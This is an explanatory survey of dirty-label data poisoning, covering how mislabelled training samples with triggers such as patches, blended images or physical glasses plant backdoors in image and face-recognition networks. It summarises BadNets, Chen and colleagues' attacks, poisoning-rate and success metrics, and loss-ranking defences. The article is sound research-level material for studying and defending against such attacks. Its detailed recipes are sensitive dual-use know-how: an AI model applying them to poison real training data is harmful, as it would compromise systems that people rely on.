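# Dirty-label data poisoning: how mislabelled training data from contractors and IoT devices plants backdoors in deep learning models

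## What labels, triggers and backdoors are

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. In its dirty-label form, an attacker adds examples that contain a hidden signal, the trigger, and a label that contradicts what the example shows. A model trained on such data behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger appears. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Researchers first planted backdoors with mislabelled images in 2017, and others have since done it with sound, text and network traffic records. The attacks usually target deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image and speech recognition. These networks need more labelled data than most developers can gather alone, so developers take data from contractors, volunteers, websites and connected devices.

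### Learning from labelled examples

Most of this research concerns supervised classification. A developer collects pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input such as a photograph and $y_i$ is its label, one of a fixed list of classes. The model is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input into a class, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training searches for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, express this as an average over all $n$ pairs, which amounts to

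$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_1),\,y_1)+\cdots+\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_n),\,y_n)}{n}.$$

The formula contains the label but nothing about what the photograph really shows. If a picture of a frog is labelled "airplane", training adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to classify that picture as an airplane. The adjustment is large because the usual training procedure gives extra weight to examples that the model currently gets wrong.

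After training, the developer measures accuracy on a test set of inputs not used in training. CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, ran the standard dirty-label attack on it. They put a white square in the lower right corner of 500 training images (1%) and changed the labels to "airplane". A ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, classified 93.57% of clean test images correctly when trained on the untouched set and 93.01% when trained on the poisoned set. The difference is 56 images out of 10,000, and a developer who has only the poisoned set never sees the higher figure. The poisoned network classified 99.67% of images with the white square as "airplane".

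*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears, so accuracy on clean inputs does not show whether a model has one. A larger clean test set would not help, and neither would a test set taken from the supplied data. About 1% of those test images would have both the square and the false label, so the network would answer "airplane" and the scoring would count that as correct. Test images with the square and their true labels would expose the backdoor at once, but the developer would have to know the trigger to make them.

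*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoor poisoning from two other kinds. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's overall error, while targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few particular inputs that carry no trigger. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches indiscriminate poisoning, since it worsens the metrics that developers watch.

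### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

The white-square attack is dirty-label because the attacker adds the square to images of frogs, trucks and dogs and relabels them as airplanes. In a clean-label attack, the attacker instead alters images of airplanes and keeps their correct labels. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) likewise distinguishes dirty-label attacks, which alter samples from outside the target class and relabel them, from clean-label attacks, which alter samples from inside it.

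The false label does much of the work. A frog, a truck and a dog that all carry the label "airplane" have little in common except the square, so the square is the easiest thing for the network to learn from them. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes the trigger in this situation as a strong shortcut during training. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, make the same point with two sums. For $n$ clean examples and $m$ poisoned ones, where $x'_j$ is an input with the trigger and $y_t$ is the target label, training minimises

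$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t).$$

The first sum is small when the model classifies clean images correctly, and the second is small when it gives the attacker's chosen label to images containing the trigger. A large network can make both small, because hardly any clean image has a white square in its corner and so reducing one sum barely interferes with reducing the other. In the face-recognition experiments of Wenger and colleagues, the loss of poisoned models on clean photographs closely followed that of models trained without poison.

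When stamped images are correctly labelled, the trigger is of little use as a shortcut, because the network can recognise an airplane from its wings. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by stamping only images that already belonged to the target class. Even with a quarter of that class stamped, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten possible target classes. They then distorted the stamped images slightly, so that a person still sees an airplane but the network has difficulty classifying the picture and relies on the trigger instead. Such clean-label attacks work, but NIST observes that they typically need more poisoned samples. Results for one kind of attack therefore do not transfer to the other. For example, a defence that looks for mismatches between picture and label cannot detect clean-label poisoning, a limitation Luo and colleagues acknowledge in their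 own method.

Label-only poisoning is a borderline case of dirty-label poisoning because the attacker changes labels but no training image carries the trigger. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies one such attack, called FLIP. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with carefully selected false labels on 3% of the data classified 99.7% of triggered images from the chosen class as the attacker's class.

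### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe nearly every experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or added. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define it as

$$\rho = \frac{|\mathcal{I}_p|}{N},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_p$ is the set of poisoned examples and $N$ the size of the training set. In the white-square attack this is 500/50,000, or 1%. If the attacker adds $m$ new samples to $n$ clean ones instead of altering existing ones, the rate becomes $m/(n+m)$.

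Poisoning rates are hard to compare across data sets of different sizes. Wenger and colleagues report that their attacks needed 15–25% of the training data, but their clean training set held only about 430 photographs, so a 25% rate means roughly 140 poisoned ones. The white-square attack needed 500 poisoned images at a rate of 1%.

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly:

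$$\mathrm{CA} = \frac{\text{number of clean test inputs with } f_\theta(x)=y}{\text{number of clean test inputs}}.$$

The attacker wants this number to stay where it would have been without the poison.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. If $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added and $y_t$ is again the target label, then by the definition of Tsipras and colleagues

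$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs with } y\neq y_t \text{ and } f_\theta(T(x))=y_t}{\text{number of test inputs with } y\neq y_t}.$$

The condition $y\neq y_t$ excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so if the target is "airplane", the count covers the other 9,000.

Papers differ on that condition, which matters when success rates are low. Gao and colleagues and Abbasi and colleagues omit it from their definitions. Without it, a faultless classifier with ten equally common classes would score 10% by recognising real airplanes. Wenger and colleagues' backdoor-free face-recognition models, which distinguished between ten people, had a success rate of about 10%, probably for this reason. With ten classes, a success rate near 10% after a defence may therefore mean that the backdoor is gone.

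A clean model can also score above zero under the stricter definition, because it makes mistakes. Dey and Islam, who count only images from the class under attack, found that a network trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as "cat" and 0.1% of truck images with the trigger as "deer".

### What the trigger looks like and where it works

The appearance of the trigger and the range of inputs on which it works are separate properties of an attack, but they are easy to confuse.

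A patch trigger is a small visible pattern on part of the input, like the white square. An imperceptible trigger changes the input in a way that people do not notice. WaNet, for example, bends the whole image slightly, while *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) adds faint noise that differs from image to image. A physical trigger is an object in front of the camera, such as a pair of sunglasses, so the attacker can use the backdoor without editing the digital image. These categories overlap somewhat, since a sticker on a road sign is both a patch and a physical object.

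A backdoor is universal if its trigger works on inputs of any class, and partial if it works only on inputs from source classes the attacker has picked. Gao and colleagues call these "class-agnostic" and "class-specific" backdoors. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) instead uses "universal" for a backdoor that can send inputs to any target class. Its attack reached all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet-1K photograph collection with 0.15% of the training data poisoned.

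To make a backdoor partial, the attacker adds cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Luo and colleagues built a partial backdoor by stamping the white square on 250 automobiles and relabelling them "airplane". They also stamped it on 250 images from the other classes, excluding airplanes, and kept those labels. In the resulting training set, the square predicts "airplane" only when it appears on an automobile. The trained network classified 97.75% of stamped automobiles as airplanes, and the square wrongly triggered the backdoor on only 2.3% of stamped images from other classes.

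An attacker may want this restriction to avoid discovery. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) describes an employee whose special sunglasses make a face-recognition system identify him or her as the company's chief executive. If the glasses worked for everyone, a colleague could set off the backdoor by accident and report it.

Luo and colleagues call trigger type and backdoor type "orthogonal concepts", meaning that the choice of one does not determine the other. For example, *CASSOCK* (2022) uses a see-through patch on images of planes relabelled "horse", and an opaque version of the same patch on the cover samples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes stop signs that have a sticker on them and are labelled "speed limit".

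| Look of the trigger | Universal backdoor | Partial backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Luo and colleagues: white square, any image becomes "airplane", 99.67% success | Luo and colleagues: white square, only automobiles become "airplane", 97.75% success |
| Imperceptible | Luo and colleagues: slight warping with WaNet, any image becomes "airplane", 99.32% success | *CASSOCK*: see-through patch, planes become "horse" |
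| Physical | Wenger and colleagues: sunglasses, any wearer becomes the target person, 94–100% success depending on the network | *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*: sticker, stop signs become "speed limit" |

There is less evidence for the lower two cells of the right-hand column. A see-through patch is fainter than a white square but not necessarily invisible, and the stop-sign example defines success only on stop signs, so it does not show what the sticker would do to other signs. Still, a trigger's appearance does not determine whether its backdoor is universal or partial, because cover samples can carry any trigger. A defence that has beaten many different triggers, all of them universal, has therefore not been shown to work against partial backdoors. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) criticises several earlier defences for claiming to handle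 partial backdoors when their main assumptions fitted universal ones.

### An attacker who supplies data

In most dirty-label research, the attacker is a data supplier. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons part of a data set before sending it to the data curator, the party that gathers data and prepares it for training, and who has no control over what happens next. Wenger and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know the trained model's architecture or parameters, since neither is needed to stamp a square on a picture.

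To use the backdoor, the attacker must later present the trigger to the trained model. With a physical trigger, this can be as simple as putting on a pair of sunglasses. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

A supplier of finished models has far more power because it also runs the training, and can design the loss function so that the model learns to evade known defences. The customer may be able to do little more than check accuracy on a separate validation set, a test that a backdoored model passes.

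Studies differ in what they assume the curator has. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, describes a trusted set of clean samples as a standard assumption. Luo and colleagues assume only that the curator can see all the training data and controls the training.

Supplying data is one of six routes to a backdoor, or attack surfaces, that Gao and colleagues distinguish:

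- code poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the software libraries on which developers build their models;
- outsourcing, where a customer hands the training to a service that plants the backdoor;
- pretrained models, where a developer adapts a published model that already contains one;
- data collection, where a developer trains honestly on data from sources that an attacker has reached;
- collaborative learning, such as federated learning, where devices keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them;
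- post-deployment attacks, where the attacker alters the parameters of a model already in use, for instance by flipping bits in a computer's memory.

An attack by a data supplier falls under data collection, but in 2020 Gao and colleagues discussed the stamp-and-relabel attack mainly under outsourcing. Their example of a data-collection attack was clean-label poisoning, whose samples can pass a visual check. NIST also considers clean-label attacks the more realistic threat, as do Abad and colleagues.

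Luo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 review, defend the dirty-label assumption for bought data. They argue that inspecting every sample costs too much and that a supplier caught with a few mislabelled images can pass them off as noise. Whether an attacker can mislabel data depends on who assigns the labels. A contractor who supplies both pictures and labels needs no further access to carry out a dirty-label attack. Someone who submits a suspicious file to a malware-analysis platform, where antivirus software assigns the label, controls only the file, so clean-label poisoning is the natural option.

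## Up to 2017: the first backdoors planted with mislabelled images

Poisoning research began with spam filters and worm detectors. These systems learned from messages and network traffic that strangers sent, so an attacker could supply training data without breaking into anything. In *Wild Patterns*, their 2018 survey of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006–2010.

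A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Detectors such as Autograph and Polygraph collected suspicious traffic, found strings of bytes that the samples shared, and used these strings as signatures to block later traffic. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006), the attacking machine first made Autograph treat it as suspicious, then sent traffic resembling ordinary requests. Autograph derived signatures from those requests and so blocked legitimate users. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) exploited the imprecise automatic classifiers that sort traffic before a detector learns from it. The classifiers labelled specially crafted harmless samples as worms, which prevented Polygraph from producing an accurate signature. These samples were mislabelled,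 as in dirty-label poisoning, but the attack installed no trigger.

*Paragraph*, also published in 2006, by Newsome, Karp and Song, described an attack that needed no wrong labels. The worm carried extra byte strings that played no part in the infection. Polygraph included these strings in its signature, so later copies of the worm escaped detection by leaving some of them out. This let the worm infect 33% of vulnerable machines, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%.

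Two years later Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in good mail. The attack messages were spam containing tens of thousands of everyday words. For example, a word that appears in 20 of 5,000 good messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages has a raw spam score of about 0.05. After 101 attack messages, it appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to about 0.83. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of good messages. The attack messages were correctly labelled, since they were spam.

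Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures how much each training message harms the filter. They trained a small filter with and without the suspect message and compared its mistakes on 50 other messages. The test caught every message of the everyday-words attack and flagged no ordinary spam. It failed against a narrower attack, in which the spam contained only words likely to occur in one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. That spam had little effect on how the filter classified the messages the defender could test.

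Most poisoning at the time showed up as lost accuracy, and Biggio and Roli still defined it in 2018 as an attempt to increase errors at test time. A good test set therefore seemed a reasonable defence. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) pointed out that a validation set, labelled examples that the developer keeps out of training, would have exposed an earlier attack on collaborative deep learning. In that attack, Shen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues set out to build a model that would pass this check.

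### BadNets: an attacker who also runs the training

The victim in *BadNets* is a customer who lacks the computing power to train a large network. The customer chooses the network's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers, and sends it to a cloud service. The service returns trained parameters $\Theta'$. Since the customer does not fully trust the service, he or she accepts the result only if

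$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the accuracy of the network $F_{\Theta'}$ on a private validation set $D_{\text{valid}}$ and $a^*$ is the lowest accuracy the customer will accept.

The attacker is the cloud service, so it controls the training as well as the data. It can add false examples, change the training settings or set the parameters by hand. It cannot see the validation set, and it cannot change the architecture without the customer noticing.

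The fixed architecture was the main technical obstacle. An attacker free to change it could add a second network that detects the trigger, plus a final layer that overrides the normal answer whenever the trigger is detected. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether the customer's own network could do both jobs if only its parameters changed. They used poisoned training data to find suitable parameters.

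Their first test used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network that classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. They tried two patch triggers in the bottom right corner, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. That corner was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. To poison the training set, they picked images at random and added copies stamped with the trigger and given new labels, leaving the originals in place. For example, the training set contained both a 7 labelled "7" and a stamped copy of it labelled "8".

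Gu and colleagues relabelled the stamped copies in two ways. In the single-target attack, they gave stamped images of one digit the label of one other digit, and tested all 90 possible pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error on stamped images, counted against the attacker's labels, was at most 0.09%, with the highest error for stamped 1s labelled as 5s. In *BadNets*, the expanded journal version of 2019, Gu, Liu and colleagues report that error on clean images ranged from 0.45% to 0.67% over the 90 networks, against 0.5% for the network without a backdoor, so a customer could not have told them apart by their accuracy on clean images.

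In the all-to-all attack, each stamped digit received the label of the next digit up. This is harder to learn because the network has to recognise the digit as well as detect the pixel. It failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of stamped images and misclassified 0.48% of clean ones, compared with 0.50% of clean images for a network trained only on clean data. A backdoor's output can therefore depend on the image as well as the trigger.

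Gu and colleagues poisoned large shares of the training set, trying 10%, 33% and 50%. Larger shares lowered the error on stamped images and raised it on clean ones, but 10% was already enough to plant the backdoor. In some of the attacks, they also had to change the training settings, including the step size and the number of images processed at once, before the training error would settle. Unlike a cloud service, a data supplier can't change those settings, so the digit experiments alone do not prove that every one of these backdoors would have formed under a victim's own settings.

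The experimenters next used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, grouped into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and a network that first locates a sign in a scene and then classifies it. They pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower near the bottom of stop signs in the training photographs, and labelled the altered signs "speed limit". Each trigger was about as big as a Post-it note would be on a real sign.

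| Trigger on the sign | Stop signs classified as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The averages support the claim that the networks would pass validation, though less firmly for the bomb trigger than for the other two. However, the last column shows that all three backdoored networks were worse than the honestly trained network at recognising real speed-limit signs, the class whose label the attacker had misused. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on these signs was 12 percentage points lower. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect for each class might have become suspicious. The digit networks show no comparable weakness in their overall error on clean images.

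A second version of the attack gave signs stamped with the yellow square random wrong labels. The resulting network classified only 1.3% of stamped signs correctly. A network without the backdoor classified 82.0% of the same signs correctly, so the square itself hid little of the information needed to recognise them.

Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, although the squares in its training images had all been pasted in by computer. One photograph is not enough to calculate a success rate, but it shows that a trigger added digitally during training can later work as a physical object.

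In the last experiment, a second user downloaded the backdoored American network and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, a common way to save computing time. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived the retraining. The attackers then strengthened the backdoor by tampering with the American network directly, which a data supplier could not do. They multiplied by 20 the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger. This reduced accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1% and on clean ones to 68.3%.

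### Chen and colleagues: an attacker who only adds data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, objected that the control over model and training data in *BadNets* made the attack less realistic. Their own attacker doesn't know the architecture, the parameters or any of the victim's training data, and can only add some samples of his or her own. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training set with $N$ samples, the victim unknowingly trains on

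$$\mathcal{D}^{\text{poison}} = \mathcal{D} \cup \{(x^p_1, y^t), \ldots, (x^p_n, y^t)\}, \qquad n \ll N,$$

where each $x^p_i$ is a poisoned image and $y^t$ is the target label. The example is a company that replaces its door badges with face recognition. One dishonest member of the team that collects and labels the photographs could add the samples, and could later enter under the name of a colleague with access to more rooms.

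The experimenters used about 600,000 video stills of 1,283 people. They set aside separate images for making the poison, so that the simulated attacker never used the victim's training photographs. The victim trained a face-recognition network called DeepID from scratch. Without poison, it recognised 97.83% of test images correctly. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85, a stricter rule than taking the most likely class.

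The smallest attack used five samples. The attacker made five copies of one photograph of a face, added slight random noise to each (at most 5 steps up or down on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the network gave the wrong name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. All the test images came from that one photograph, so the experiment does not show that the attack would work on a new photograph of the same face. The attacker also has no pattern that can be put on other faces. By the definitions in section 1, the attack is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor with a trigger.

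**Blending.** Here the trigger is a whole image $k$, which the attacker mixes into a photograph $x$:

$$\Pi^{\text{blend}}_{\alpha}(k, x) = \alpha \cdot k + (1-\alpha)\cdot x.$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how visible the trigger is. If a pixel has the value 100 in the photograph and 250 in the trigger, $\alpha = 0.2$ gives $0.2 \cdot 250 + 0.8 \cdot 100 = 130$, while $\alpha = 0.02$ gives 103. The attacker can choose a low ratio for the training images, which a person might inspect, and a higher one when using the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random coloured noise as triggers. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the cartoon showed through like a watermark, but the noise was hard to notice.

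**Accessories.** A person standing before a camera can't blend an image into the whole scene. The second kind of trigger therefore covers only part of the face, as a pair of glasses would:

$$\Pi^{\text{accessory}}(k, x)_{i,j} = m_{i,j}\,k_{i,j} + (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j}.$$

The indices $i,j$ give a pixel's position. The value $m_{i,j}$ is 1 where the glasses cover the face and 0 where the trigger image is transparent, so covered pixels come from the glasses and all others from the photograph. A combined method multiplies $m_{i,j}$ by the blend ratio $\alpha$, which makes each covered pixel a mixture of glasses and face. The attacker can then add nearly invisible glasses to the training photographs and wear solid ones later.

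| Trigger | Samples added | Strength in training | Strength at test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy photograph | 5 | – | – | 100% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 57 | solid | solid | about 90% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 57 | 0.2 | solid | above 90% |
| Large black-framed glasses | 57 | 0.2 | solid | 7.25% |
| Hello Kitty | 115 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00% |
| Random noise | 115 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.74% |
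| Random noise | 115 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43% |

About 50 samples are enough for the sunglasses, but not for every trigger. When the trigger appeared only faintly in the training images, the black-framed glasses needed roughly ten times as many samples as the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the frames are harder for the network to associate with the target person because they cover less of the face. With 577 samples, every pair of glasses worked more than 90% of the time.

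The poisoning barely changed accuracy on clean images. Accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98% with the glasses, and fell below 97% with the blended images only at 1,154 samples. Glasses of a different design never triggered the backdoor.

Adding 115 samples poisons only about 0.02% of the 600,000 images, but all the poisoned images carry one person's name, which makes the attack somewhat easier to notice. The data set holds fewer than 470 images per person on average, so 115 additions would make up about a fifth of an average person's images, and 577 would outnumber the real ones. Someone who looked through the target person's folder would have a good chance of finding a stranger. Counting images per person would help less, because the clean data set was already very uneven. Chen and colleagues rejected such counts as a defence for that reason.

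They also tried a standard outlier test, which averaged all the training images and discarded the 5% furthest from that average. It removed none of the poisoned samples from the single-photograph attack or the faint-glasses attack. This is not very surprising, since the test used only the images, and a photograph of a face with faint glasses looks ordinary even when it is labelled with the wrong name.

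Starting from a network trained on clean data made some triggers harder to plant, but not all. Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, already trained on 2.6 million other photographs, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. The faint sunglasses needed 577 samples for 85.44% success, where 57 had been enough against DeepID. The random noise became easier to plant, with 11 samples giving 99.86% success.

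The final experiments used real glasses. Five friends of the experimenters each posed at five angles in a pair of sunglasses and again in a pair of reading glasses, which gave 50 photographs. The attacker left out one person at a time and poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four wearing the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited images. The experimenters then tested whether the network would identify the fifth person, whose face was not in the training data, as the target.

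Results varied widely between people. With the sunglasses, two of the five people succeeded in every photograph after the attacker had added 40 samples, while the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, though everyone succeeded in at least one photograph after 80 samples. Each person had only five test photographs, so one photograph changes a success rate by 20 percentage points, and the differences between people are imprecise. Some successful photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses.

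Chen and colleagues found that the attacker here had to add real photographs of people wearing the glasses as well as edited images. This takes more work than one would expect from the Post-it photograph, but an insider could do it with a pair of shop-bought glasses and a few willing friends. Later experiments with physical triggers used larger collections of real photographs.

### Why a wrong label makes the trigger easy to learn

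Neither attack identifies the trigger to the network. The network learns it because of how training corrects errors, as a short calculation can show.

In its last step, a classifier computes a score $z_c$ for every class $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The usual loss for one example with label $y$ is the cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p_y$. It is close to zero when the network gives the label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training changes each score in proportion to the derivative of the loss, which has a simple form:

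$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = \begin{cases} p_c - 1 & \text{if } c = y \\ p_c & \text{if } c \neq y. \end{cases}$$

Each example therefore pushes the score of its own label up with force $1 - p_y$ and the score of every other class $c$ down with force $p_c$. A correctly labelled airplane pushes the "airplane" score up with force 0.05 if the network already gives that label a probability of 0.95. A frog mislabelled "airplane" pushes the same score up with force 0.99 if the network gives that label a probability of 0.01, which is about twenty times as hard.

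In the white-square attack on CIFAR-10, 500 mislabelled images with a force of 0.99 each give a total upward pull of 495 on the "airplane" score. The 5,000 real airplanes, with a force of 0.05 each, give 250. Mislabelled images that make up 1% of the training set can therefore pull the score up more than all the real airplanes combined.

This imbalance develops during training. At the start, a network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so every example, correctly labelled or not, has a pull of about 0.9. As the network learns to recognise frogs and airplanes, the pull of the correctly labelled examples weakens. The pull of the frogs mislabelled as airplanes grows, because the network gives them a lower and lower probability of being airplanes. Once the network has learned the trigger, their loss is small and their pull weakens too.

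The pull explains why training keeps working on the mislabelled images but not why it settles on the trigger. For that, it helps to look at the weights of the last layer. The score is $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ is the latent representation (the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute for the image), $w_c$ is the list of weights for class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. One training step changes the weights for the label by an amount proportional to $(1-p_y)\,h$. As a simplification, suppose that the representation of poisoned image $i$ is the sum of a part $u_i$ for its real content and a part $v$ for the trigger, which is the same every time. The $m$ poisoned images together then change the weights for the target label in proportion to

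$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)\,u_i \;+\; v\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the target label for image $i$.

The second term, $495\,v$ in the white-square example, grows with every poisoned image because the trigger is the one feature they all share. The first term is a mixture of frogs, trucks, dogs and other things, so its parts reinforce one another much less. If the attacker has relabelled about 50 of the 5,000 frogs, the other 4,950 still carry the label "frog", and any change that pushes frogs in general towards "airplane" increases the loss on all of them. Hardly any clean image contains the square, so the second term increases the loss on almost none of them. The digit experiments in *BadNets* are an especially clear case, since each stamped digit had an unstamped copy with the true label, and only the trigger could account for the difference in labels.

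Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the first layer of their digit networks responded specifically to the trigger. Their traffic-sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. However, three groups of neurons in a late layer of those networks became active only when the trigger was present.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry later found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that stamping correctly labelled images works poorly, and the same calculation explains why. If the network already gives a stamped airplane a 0.95 probability of being an airplane, the image pulls with a force of only 0.05, so training on it does little to teach the network the square.

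The calculation also helps explain Chen and colleagues' uneven results. If training adds a multiple of $v$ to the target's weights, the target's score for an image with the same trigger rises by that multiple of $v \cdot v$, the squared length of $v$. A trigger that changes the representation only slightly therefore needs more poisoned samples to have the same effect, which fits the difference between thin black frames and large sunglasses. A stronger trigger at test time should raise the score further, and the success rate with the random noise did rise from 53.74% to 97.43% when the attacker blended it in at 0.5 instead of 0.2.

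However, a stronger trigger in the training images does not always help. With 115 poisoned samples and a test strength of 0.2, the attack using the Hello Kitty cartoon succeeded 83.00% of the time after training at strength 0.02, but only 75.44% after training at 0.05. This is probably because training increases the weight the network puts on the cartoon only until the network gives the poisoned images their false label. A fainter cartoon needs more weight to produce that label, so the network then reacts more strongly to a clearer one in the attack.

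## 2018 and 2019: whether wrong labels can be spotted

A false label makes a trigger easy to learn, but it also makes the poisoned sample easy to recognise. Anyone who sees a picture of a truck labelled "bird" can spot the mistake without knowing anything about triggers. Tsipras and colleagues made this their main objection to dirty-label poisoning in 2019. They argued that even a rudimentary filter flags mislabelled images, and that a person will probably inspect whatever it flags.

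### Ranking images by loss

To test this, they took a CIFAR-10 training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images, which a curator could get from a trusted source or check by hand. They then computed this classifier's loss on every image in the poisoned set and looked at the images with the highest loss. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the image's label, so the loss is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

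About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss. A random choice of 300 images would contain only 0.6 poisoned ones on average, and the chance of seeing any at all would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{100}{50{,}000}\right)^{300}\approx 0.45.$$

A curator who inspects images at random would therefore probably miss the attack, but following the ranking turns up about one poisoned image in every 15. Including the 1,024 clean images, the curator has to inspect less than 3% of the data.

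The ranking is more useful for detecting an attack than for cleaning the data. Deleting the 20 images would leave about 80 mislabelled ones, and Tsipras and colleagues found that 75 were enough for a very effective backdoor. But a curator who has seen several trucks and frogs labelled "bird", all with the same black-and-white pattern in the corner, can search the remaining images for that pattern.

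### Poisoning with correct labels

As section 1 described, simply stamping images that already belong to the target class mostly fails, even when a quarter of the class is stamped (1,250 images, or 2.5% of the training set). Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the stamped images harder to classify, in two ways.

The first used a generative adversarial network, a model $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. For an image $x_1$ of the target class and an image $x_2$ of another class, they searched for the lists $z_1$ and $z_2$ whose generated images came closest to the originals. They then generated a mixture,

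$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\, z_2\big),$$

and stamped the trigger on it. At $\tau = 0.2$ the picture still looked like the target class.

The other method used adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to mislead a classifier. With a separate, already trained classifier, they looked for the altered image with the highest loss within a fixed distance of the original:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_p\,\le\,\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;\mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta).$$

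They settled on $\varepsilon = 300$, measured as straight-line distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if the change were spread evenly, each value would move by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. All the images they inspected at this setting still matched their labels.

With 75 perturbed images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes, while plain stamping was ineffective with fewer than 300 images. The perturbations also worked better than the generated mixtures, probably because the mixtures were blurry. A network can learn to label a blurry picture with a trigger "bird" while giving the trigger little weight, so the features of a truck in a sharp picture easily outweigh the trigger. Adding a little random noise to the stamped images strengthened the attack and adding a lot weakened it, which supports this explanation.

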